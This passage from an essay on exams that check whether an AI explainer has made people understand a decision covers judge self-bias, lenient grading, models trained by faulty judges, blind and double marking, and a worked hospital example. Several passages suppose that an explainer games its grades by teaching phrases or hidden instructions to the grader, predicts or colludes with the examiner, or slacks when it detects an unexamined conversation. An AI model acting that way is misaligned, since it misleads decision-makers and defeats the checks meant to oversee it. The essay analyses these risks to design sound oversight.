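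A judge's bias towards its own answers can be measured as a ratio, which is 1.5 if the judge wrongly passes 15% of the failures in its own answers and 10% of those in others'. On a test of following instructions, all but one judge had a ratio above 1, though the bias was statistically significant for only two. On programming problems, most judges significantly favoured themselves, and GPT-5's ratio was about 20. GPT-5 was also among the most accurate judges on those problems, at 97%, so its large ratio comes from a small number of mistakes. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

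Judges may also favour their own comments on students' work. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 with nine teaching assistants who gave feedback on programming students' answers. Human experts rated o1's feedback higher on average than the assistants', but o1 rated its own feedback higher still.

A preference for familiar text can reflect real quality. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels of model judges, cites earlier work showing that simple comparisons can confuse familiarity with quality. The same problem would arise in an exam, because a resident who remembers the explainer's phrases may also remember more of what it taught.

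None of these studies tested whether a person earns extra marks by repeating a model's phrases. In *Preference Leakage*, judges favoured models trained on the judges' own output, which suggests that a judge could also favour a person who has learned from it. An organiser could test this by writing correct and incorrect answers, wording each one both plainly and in the explainer's style, and checking whether the grader accepts more of the answers in the explainer's style. The incorrect answers matter most. If the explainer's style raises the grader's acceptance of wrong answers from 20% to 30%, an examinee who knows half the subject gains 5 percentage points by learning phrases.

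### What lenient grading does to a score

If *p* is the examinee's true competence, *a* the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the expected score is

*s = pa + (1 − p)b*

If a grader accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, an examinee who answers half the questions correctly would score 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30, or 62.5%. With the same grader, scores would range from 30% for someone who gets every answer wrong to 95% for someone who gets every answer right.

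The effect on passing is larger. On an exam of 20 questions with a pass mark of 12, the examinee who is right half the time passes about 25% of the time under perfect grading and about 68% with the lenient grader.

An auditor who knows *a* and *b* can recover the average competence of a group:

*p = (s − b) / (a − b) = (0.625 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.5*

The correction fixes the auditor's estimate but not the explainer's reward. With this grader, one more point of true competence *p* adds 0.65 points to the score. One more point of *b*, which the explainer might gain by teaching impressive phrases, adds 1 − *p* points. If both take the same effort, teaching phrases raises the score more than teaching understanding whenever competence is below 35%. Lenient grading therefore does the most harm at the start of a difficult explanation, when the examinee understands very little.

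### What models learn from a faulty judge

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied what a model learns when another model grades it. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore earned a higher average reward than "I don't know" only when the grader was more than 50% likely to accept the answer.

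The graders included five judges from different developers, which were similar in size to the trained models and had to rely on their own knowledge. For comparison, other models were trained using a program that matched each answer against an answer key. One of the judges, Qwen3.5-9B, at first accepted 70% to 80% of the answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained with it learned to answer every question. Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

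The strict judges were especially likely to reject answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Llama correctly answered twelve such questions among its 750 training questions, and the Qwen judge rejected eleven of those answers. Before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 other former states. Afterwards it answered "I don't know" for 98% of them, although it still answered questions about present-day states. When trained with the answer key, it answered "I don't know" for only 2%.

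This is because, if a judge accepts only one correct answer in twelve, even a model that is always right scores an average of about 0.08 for answering, while "I don't know" scores 0.5. But Llama also refused 62% to 95% of the former-state answers that its own judge would have accepted.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance changed the verdicts on those twelve answers by hand. The grader was otherwise about as lenient as the answer key. Llama refused to name 5% of the other former-state capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when it rejected them all. Llama had not lost that information, because when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused.

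Other mistakes spread much less. When a judge rewarded a particular wrong answer, the model usually memorised it for that question, and only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. The judges' correct knowledge also spread very little. The form of answers did spread, though, and in all eight runs where the grader rewarded long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions too.

The results don't transfer directly to a comprehension exam, which adds a person between the explainer and the grader, but they suggest how training an explainer on a model's grades could go wrong. Suppose the examinee answers 90% of the groundwater questions correctly, but the grader accepts only 40% of correct answers on this topic and 5% of wrong ones. Answering then earns an average of 0.365 marks per question. If "I don't know" earns half a mark, the explainer would get more reward by leaving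 the residents unsure about their wells. The total score might hardly change, since Yue and Vance found that the lost category didn't show up in overall accuracy or the overall rate of "I don't know".

By the same reasoning, a single wrong answer in the key for one dam should do little harm to explanations of the next dam, provided nobody reuses the question. A grader that always marks down informal answers, or always rewards long ones, would do more harm because the explainer could learn to teach every examinee to answer formally or at length.

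Grading can go wrong even with an answer key. On one set of questions, a program that compared answers with short reference answers rejected 37% to 39% of those that a later check judged correct, because the wording didn't match. Llama then refused 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs ended with the model answering "I don't know" to everything. Exam organisers therefore need to test the key and the grader together.

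Yue and Vance also tried training without a judge or an answer key. They sampled 32 answers from the untrained model and rewarded it for giving the answer that at least 20 of them agreed on, or for "I don't know" if there wasn't one. On average, this came within 0.2 points out of 100 of training with the answer key. The result doesn't settle whether to take the key from the explainer, because the training was meant to teach the model when to answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer 32 times is rewarded for it, and one of the models did answer too readily on questions where it was overconfident. If the explainer had misread the groundwater survey, this method would reinforce the mistake.

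The main experiments covered only short factual answers and small models. On a different task, the judges' rejections didn't concentrate in particular categories, so it is unclear how common such blind spots are.

### Teachers who grade their own pupils

School exams provide evidence of what happens when the people who teach a subject also grade the exams. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) examines New York's Regents exams, which pupils must pass to graduate from high school. Until 2012, teachers at a pupil's own school graded them, though not necessarily the pupil's own teacher. The main pass marks were 55 and 65 out of 100, depending on the diploma.

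The researchers examined about 1.6 million exams taken in New York City between 2004 and 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the pass marks and found that, compared with this curve, too few scores fell just below each pass mark and too many fell at or just above it. They estimated that teachers had inflated 43.9% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short, or about 6% of all exams.

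Some of the score inflation came from a rule meant to make grading more accurate. In mathematics and science, teachers had to regrade exams that scored between 60 and 64. In 2011 the state told schools to stop regrading exams just below the pass marks, and inflation fell by about 80%. In 2012 it moved grading to central locations and used teachers from other schools, and the remaining inflation disappeared.

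A grader with nothing to gain from a pass can still be lenient. Teachers inflated 41.3% of the scores near the pass marks in schools where an experiment linked staff bonuses to results, among other measures, and 44.2% in schools without the bonuses. Inflation was also common before the state began holding schools accountable for their results. Dee and colleagues conclude that the teachers were probably trying to help pupils avoid the consequences of failing. An employee of the dam company who has spent a week with the residents and likes them could be lenient too.

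Inflated scores helped some pupils and hurt others. They raised the chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points, but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by 9.8 points. The researchers suggest that some pupils moved on without learning the basics. If a resident of the valley passes when she shouldn't, nobody might explain the dam to her again before she decides whether to sell her house.

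### Blind marking, double marking and seeded answers

*Blind marking* hides information that could influence the grader. For this exam, that should include the examinee's name, which explainer taught her, and how close she is to passing. Names and backgrounds can influence models too. Hardy gave ChatGPT the same child's essay twice and changed only whether the prompt described the child as White or Black. The essay scored 1 out of 2 the first time and 0 the second. This single demonstration doesn't show how often such differences occur, but removing the information takes almost no effort.

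Hiding the running total is just as easy. One grader can mark everyone's answer to question 1 and another can mark everyone's answer to question 2, while a program adds up the scores, so neither grader knows who needs one more point. The New York reform is evidence for using outside graders, but it changed both who graded and where, so we can't tell from it how much anonymity alone would help.

Blind marking doesn't hide the explainer's wording. The organisers could have a third model restate each answer plainly before grading, but that model might accidentally correct a muddled answer. It is safer to grade both the original and the restatement, and have a person review any answer whose two versions receive different marks.

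Grading text also lets an examinee address the grader. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models can't yet grade those essays on their own, and warns that students might hide instructions to the grader in their work. An explainer rewarded when its examinees score well could learn to teach them a phrase that has the same effect.

*Double marking* uses two graders who work separately. If an answer counts only when both accept it, and the graders from the earlier example make unrelated mistakes, about 90% of right answers and 9% of wrong ones will count. The examinee with 50% competence will then score 49.6% instead of 62.5%. If the graders' verdicts correlate at 0.5, she will score about 56%. If they always make the same mistakes, adding the second grader doesn't change her score.

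Evidence supports the worry that graders will make the same mistakes. Two teachers independently graded each essay on the Regents English exam, yet its scores were still inflated. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers about former states. The models trained on its verdicts then refused 85% and 95% of the other capitals they had known. A model and a person are therefore probably a better pair of graders than two models. Since a person can't grade everything, they could grade a random sample, every answer to a critical question, and any answers on which two models disagree.

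*Seeded answers* are prepared answers, known to be right or wrong, that the organisers mix in with the real ones to estimate *a* and *b*. If the grader accepts 95 of 100 right seeds and 30 of 100 wrong ones, the organisers can correct an observed average of 62.5% to 50%. The estimate of *b* is uncertain by about 9 points either way, so the corrected average could reasonably be anywhere from 42% to 56%, even before allowing for uncertainty in *a*. With only 20 wrong seeds, *b* would be uncertain by about 20 points.

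Yue and Vance recommend a version of this check in which, before training, developers give a judge answers known to be right and count its rejections by kind of question. Wrong seeds are a natural addition, since the 30% in the lenient-grading example comes entirely from wrong answers. They should resemble answers a resident might give, because a grader who rejects "the dam is made of cheese" may still accept a wrong answer in good technical prose. The organisers should have people write these seeds for every critical topic, some in the explainer's style and some in informal language. They should also write new seeds whenever a developer updates the grader or the explainer, since an explainer that keeps training may find wrong answers that the old seeds didn't cover.

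## A complete exam worked through with numbers

The hospital in this example and all its exam results are invented. The hospital wants to change how it checks medicine orders. At present a pharmacist checks every order before a nurse can take the medicine from the ward's locked cabinet, and patients wait 45 minutes on average. Under the proposal, software would check orders for 40 common medicines and release them within five minutes. An AI has analysed the plan and the code and will explain both to the operations manager, who must understand the change before she approves it.

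A pharmacist, a ward nurse and a safety officer first agree on the four facts that matter most:

- Pharmacists will no longer see these orders before the software releases them.
- The software judges a patient's kidneys by the latest blood test, even if that test is months old.
- If the link to the laboratory fails, the software skips the kidney check and releases the order anyway.
- A ward can go back to the old process at any time, but only for new orders.

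### Running the exam

| Step | Explainer | Question setter | Manager | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff choose the topics | Sees nothing | Gets the topics | Sees nothing | See nothing |
| 2. Setter drafts 200 questions with answers, and staff check them | Sees nothing | Reads the plan and the code | Sees nothing | See nothing |
| 3. Explainer talks with the manager | Reads the plan and the code, and hears her questions | Sees nothing | Gets the explanation | See nothing |
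| 4. Coordinator stores the explanation, then draws 20 questions | Sees nothing | Sees nothing | Sees nothing | See nothing |
| 5. Manager takes the exam | Sees nothing | Sees nothing | Reads the questions | See nothing |
| 6. Graders mark it | Sees nothing | Sees nothing | Sees nothing | Get the answers without her name, and the answer key |
| 7. Coordinator reports the result | Gets the total score | Sees nothing | Gets her score and the points she missed | See nothing |
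| **Reward** | Rises with her first score | None | None, though she may want the project to go ahead | None |

A model from a different developer writes the questions. The manager may have her own reasons for wanting to pass, so she takes the exam without a phone or an AI assistant.

Of the 200 questions, 40 are about the four critical facts and 160 are about everything else. The coordinator draws two questions on each critical fact and 12 from the rest. All are yes/no questions, and the pool includes a reversed version of each. One example, for which the right answer is no, is "A patient's last kidney test was four months ago. Will the software hold the order until there is a new one?"

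On the critical questions, the manager also gives a reason in one sentence. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) recommends something similar for testing whether shoppers understand the labels of medicines sold without a prescription. It advises following a two-way choice with an open question, since a guess between two options is right half the time.

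The manager gets 17 questions right, one more than she needs. But she gets a critical fact wrong, believing that a failed laboratory link will stop all orders. The explainer explains this point again, and she answers two fresh questions on it correctly. She then approves the change on the condition that the engineers make the software hold orders whenever the link is down. Only her first score counts towards the explainer's reward, so the explainer gains nothing by leaving difficult points for a second round.

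### Setting the pass mark

If *p* is the share of the question pool that someone would answer correctly, her chance of getting at least 16 out of 20 is

*P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) pᵏ(1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 16 to 20*

Here *C*(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* answers are right. Someone who knows nothing and guesses every answer passes 0.6% of the time. But the exam also often fails people who know enough. Someone who would get 80% of the pool right passes only about 63% of the time.

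More questions help in some cases but not in others, as these chances of passing show:

| Exam | Guesser (50%) | Competence of 70% | Competence of 80% | Competence of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 out of 20 | 0.6% | 24% | 63% | 96% |
| 32 out of 40 | Under 0.1% | 11% | 59% | 98% |
| 80 out of 100 | Under 0.1% | 2% | 56% | Over 99% |
| 28 out of 40 | 0.8% | 58% | 96% | Over 99% |

With a pass mark of 80%, someone whose competence is also 80% is about as likely to fail as to pass, however long the exam is. A longer exam does help distinguish people at 70% from people at 90%. The hospital should therefore decide which level of competence should pass and which should fail, and set the mark between them. If 80% is good enough, a pass mark of 28 out of 40 is better than 32 out of 40, but it will also pass more than half of the people at 70%. Leyton-Brown and Shoham also use 70% as their example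 of a passing grade.

These figures assume that the answers are independent. But someone who misunderstood the kidney check may get several questions wrong at once, so real scores will vary more than the table shows.

A person can also get a high total score while misunderstanding a critical fact. *Participants' understanding of a randomized controlled trial (RCT) through informed consent procedures* describes a Japanese trial of breast cancer screening in which participants averaged 78.2 on a comprehension questionnaire, but only 14.1% correctly answered the question about potential risks or discomforts. The hospital therefore needs a separate rule for the critical facts, such as requiring all eight answers to be right.

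That rule is harsh if one mistake means failing. A manager with a 95% chance of getting each critical question right will get all eight right only 66% of the time. It makes more sense to follow a mistake with more explanation and two new questions, as the hospital did. Someone who guesses on both will still get both right a quarter of the time, which is another reason to ask for a sentence of explanation.

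A developer that wants to use the explainer in many hospitals needs to know how well it works for managers in general. The FDA sets a suitable standard for this, in which the company chooses a target for each critical message before the study, based on how much harm a misunderstanding could do. The company meets the target only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above it. Suppose the target is 80%. If 85 out of 100 managers understand the point about the laboratory link, the interval starts at about 77% and the explainer misses the target. If 340 out of 400 understand it, which is also 85%, the interval starts at about 81% and the explainer meets the target.

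### How often to hold the exam

An organisation may hold the exam after only some explanations, chosen at random, as Armstrong suggested. Suppose a poor explanation saves the explainer an amount *g*, perhaps because its training also rewards short answers. If exams occur with probability *ε* and catch a poor explanation with probability *d*, a penalty *L* will outweigh the saving only when

*L > g / (εd)*

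At Armstrong's rate of one in a thousand, and with a *d* of 0.8, the penalty has to be more than 1,250 times *g*.

This assumes that good explanations never lead to a fail. If they do so with probability *f*, the explainer risks the penalty either way, and only the difference between the two risks gives it a reason to explain well:

*L > g / (ε(d − f))*

Suppose a poor explanation leaves managers at 70% competence and a good one brings them to 80%. They then fail the 20-question exam 76% of the time after the poor explanation and 37% after the good one, so the penalty has to exceed about 2,550 times *g*. A pass mark that separates good explanations from poor ones more clearly would allow a smaller penalty.

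During training, the developer can pay listeners to take exams much more often. If it examines one conversation in ten, with a *d* of 0.8 and no false fails, the penalty needs to be only 12.5 times *g*. Frequent exams also make learning more reliable. If the developer runs 10,000 training conversations and examines one in a thousand, even an explainer that always explains badly would get only about eight penalties. Training might then discourage whatever else those eight conversations had in common.

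After deployment, the model's weights no longer change, so it can't learn from penalties, but the hospital can still impose them on the company that sells it. If a good explanation costs the company 20 cents more than a poor one, a penalty of 1,250 times that amount would be $250, which a contract could easily include. The company would then have a reason to keep testing and retraining the model.

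The model itself may keep the habits it learned in training. But if it can recognise a conversation that nobody will examine, *ε* is zero for that conversation and no penalty is large enough to deter it.

The hospital would also learn very little from one exam per thousand explanations, since 5,000 explanations a year would give it only five results. For a change to medicine ordering, it should hold the exam every time. The manager may then study harder, but the hospital mainly cares that she understands the change.

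### Replacing the examiner

The steps in the first table don't guarantee that the examiner is independent. The explainer may have learned what the examiner tends to ask, or the two models may overlook the same things. To test for the first problem, the organisers can give two groups of people the same explanation, then have the regular examiner test one group and an unrelated examiner test the other.

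If one group scores 80% and the other 70%, the difference could be chance. To have an 80% probability of detecting a true difference of this size, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290*

independent answers. Twenty answers from one person are not independent, since someone who followed the explanation will tend to get most of them right. If one person's answers have a correlation of 0.1, twenty of them are worth about seven independent ones, and each group needs about 42 people.

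Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had about 50 people in each of four groups answer 20 two-choice questions. They planned the study to detect a difference of 8.6 percentage points in one direction. But scores in the group with the best explanations varied more than they had assumed, and a difference of 6.6 points between two groups was inconclusive.

An unrelated examiner may also just write harder questions. Two more groups, one for each exam, should therefore answer the questions without hearing the explanation, so that the organisers can compare how much the explanation raised scores on each exam. If both new groups score 55%, each of the four groups needs about 680 independent answers to detect a 10-point difference between the two gains.

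The closest published example of such a swap uses ordinary texts. In *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items*, Säuberli and Clematide (2024) gave six German speakers questions on ten simplified news articles. People wrote some of the questions, and GPT-4 and Llama 2 wrote the others. The six participants first guessed the answers without the article, then answered again with it. Having the article raised accuracy by 29 percentage points on the human-written questions, 26 on GPT-4's and 19 on Llama 2's. The uncertainty intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that people wrote better questions. GPT-4's questions also received the most "perfect" ratings, although many were easy to guess without the article.

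### Examining people who had no explanation

Several researchers have used control groups with human examinees. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best age for claiming a US state pension in a series of made-up cases. During practice, everyone saw the right answer after each case. One group got nothing else, another also got an explanation that added no information, and the third got a useful one. All three groups then worked through ten new cases without help.

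People who had read useful explanations earned significantly higher bonuses for accuracy than either of the other groups. Those who had read empty explanations did no better than those who had read none, but they were as satisfied with their explanations as the people who had read useful ones. The average error in years was significantly smaller with useful explanations than with empty ones, but not significantly smaller than with no explanation. An exam for the hospital could also include a group that reads empty explanations, to show whether managers learn from what the AI tells them or just from spending time on the subject.

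The programming experiment by Oertel and colleagues shows how misleading a score can be without this comparison. Participants found 80% of the planted errors in code they had generated with an AI, but they also found 66.9% of the errors in code they had never seen. Working with the AI on the code may therefore have added only about 13 points. The comparison is slightly uneven because the unseen code had five errors and the other code had four.

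### Planting a known flaw

To look for shared blind spots, the engineers can put a flaw into a copy of the plan and code that will never run on a ward. For example, the allergy check might recognise only brand names and miss an order written under a medicine's generic name. The explainer and the setter both work from this copy, and the organisers check whether the explanation mentions the flaw and whether any question would expose it. The listeners in this test should not be the people who will decide on the real change.

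The organisers need to search the whole question pool for questions that would expose the flaw. If six of the 160 non-critical questions would do so, a draw of 12 will include at least one of them only 38% of the time, so their absence from the exam doesn't prove that the setter missed the flaw. The organisers also need to plant more than one flaw. Even if the setter's questions expose 15 of 20 planted flaws, the setter's true rate of exposing flaws could reasonably be anywhere from 53% to 89%.

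Damaging the explanation on purpose is also useful, because it shows whether the exam can detect a bad one. Baer and colleagues did this with an artificial task. People saw curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, with coloured highlighting meant to show which part of each curve the AI had relied on. In the four groups, the highlighting overlapped the relevant part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Average scores in predicting the AI's choices were 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% respectively. Scores were clearly lower with the two worst kinds of explanation, but with this many people the exam couldn't reliably detect a mild fault. Even with perfect highlighting, only 14 of 51 people could describe the pattern that separated the two classes.

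The study *user testing of a clinical trial patient information sheet* gave a 21-point test to readers of either the original sheet or a revised one. When asked what the trial was trying to find out, 18 of 55 readers of the original found and understood the answer, compared with 49 of 61 readers of the revision. A fixed exam can therefore show that an explanation is poor even when its writers thought it good enough to give to patients.

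### Testing again later

Months after she approves the change, the manager may still need to remember what happens when the laboratory link fails. The organisers should therefore test the same people again after about four weeks, using new questions. Memorised answers will probably fade faster than an understanding of how the checks fit together, but people forget both, so the most useful comparison is between explainers. If two groups both start at 80% and one falls to 75% while the other falls to 60%, the explainer for the group at 60% probably relied more on memorisation. A group that heard no explanation should also take the later exam, in case people have picked up the answers from colleagues.

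None of the studies described here retested people weeks later, and none swapped the examiner for an AI that was explaining something to people. Other researchers may have published such tests, but the expected benefits of both are still based largely on reasoning.

### Reading the results

Suppose three hospitals run these checks with enough people to rule out chance, and get the following results:

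| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular examiner, with explanation | 85% | 84% | 84% |
| Unrelated examiner, with explanation | 62% | 82% | 83% |
| Regular examiner, no explanation | 55% | 80% | 54% |
| Unrelated examiner, no explanation | 55% | 79% | 55% |
| Planted flaws that either examiner's questions reached | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

With only the first row to go on, all three hospitals would think that their managers understood the change equally well.

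At Hospital A, the explanation adds 30 points on the regular examiner's questions and 7 on the unrelated examiner's. The explainer has probably learned to predict the regular examiner, or the two are cooperating. Prediction is more likely if the examiner's developer stopped updating it before the explainer's training began. But the unrelated examiner's questions could also be confusing, so the hospital should first give both exams to a few pharmacists who have read the whole plan. If they do well on both, the hospital can attribute the gap to the explanation.

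At Hospital B, the explanation adds 4 points at most. People can apparently answer most of the questions from general knowledge or from hints in the wording, so this exam can't show whether the explanation is excellent or useless. The setter should replace the questions that most people get right without an explanation.

Neither setter's questions at Hospital C cover more than a few of the planted flaws, so managers can pass without knowing where the plan might go wrong, even though the gains of 30 and 28 points look ideal. If the explainer also missed the flaws, all three models may be prone to missing the same things. If it mentioned them and neither setter asked about them, the problem is with the setters. In either case, the hospital could give the setters other material, such as test runs of the software and reports of past medication errors, and ask nurses to add questions.

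### How much separation to pay for

| What depends on the exam | Recommended arrangement | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the person's own learning | The explainer writes and marks its own quiz | A few minutes of the learner's time |
| A routine change that is easy to undo | A second model writes questions from the plan, without seeing the explanation, and a program marks them | The second model's fees, and the work of keeping its files separate |
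| A change that could hurt someone | The second model comes from another developer; people choose the topics, check the critical questions and grade the reasons | About 7 hours of checking, plus grading and the manager's time |
| Widespread or permanent harm, or an exam that trains the explainer | Separately developed setter and grader; people check every question; the organisers run all the tests of separation | About 20 hours of checking, and at least 200 hours of listeners' time |

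The hours are rough estimates that assume two people each spend three minutes on a question and check 70 questions for the third arrangement and all 200 for the fourth. Comparing examiners would require four groups of listeners, about 400 people in total. Each would take half an hour, for a total of 200 hours. The retest would add to this.

The explainer's conflict of interest hardly matters for private learning. Coding assistants and chatbots such as Claude Code and ChatGPT already have modes that teach as they work, but *Vibe Coding* (2026) notes that nobody has evaluated whether these two products' modes close the gap in understanding.

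A quiz written by the same AI that wrote the explanation is less suitable when someone has to make a serious decision. In *The use of large language models*, Gao, Varshney and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write plain-language summaries and quizzes from consent forms for cancer trials. It produced 1,335 questions on 91 forms, and 504 people tried to answer them while looking at the forms. The review *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* reports over 85% agreement between the model's answers and people's for what appears to be the same study, with errors where the model went beyond its source. At 85%, a 20-question exam would contain about three disputed answers. Gao and colleagues had an oncologist review and edit the summaries before any patient saw them, and the questions in an exam on a medical decision need the same review and editing.

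Organisations already vary other checks according to the stakes. *Vibe Coding* describes how, for 90 days, Amazon required two-person review and formal approval for changes to about 335 critical systems. A company could add a comprehension exam at the same point without requiring one for every minor change.

People paid to check questions may still miss mistakes. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested how well people understand AI-written statements about what a piece of code should do, and found that programmers judged them poorly and were overconfident. For questions about the software, the checkers should run the code where they can instead of relying on reading it.

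The invented hospital belongs in the third row of the table. It has too few managers to compare examiners properly, so the AI's developer or a regulator would have to make that comparison across many hospitals. But the hospital can plant flaws without recruiting listeners, because the organisers only have to read the explanation and the questions.
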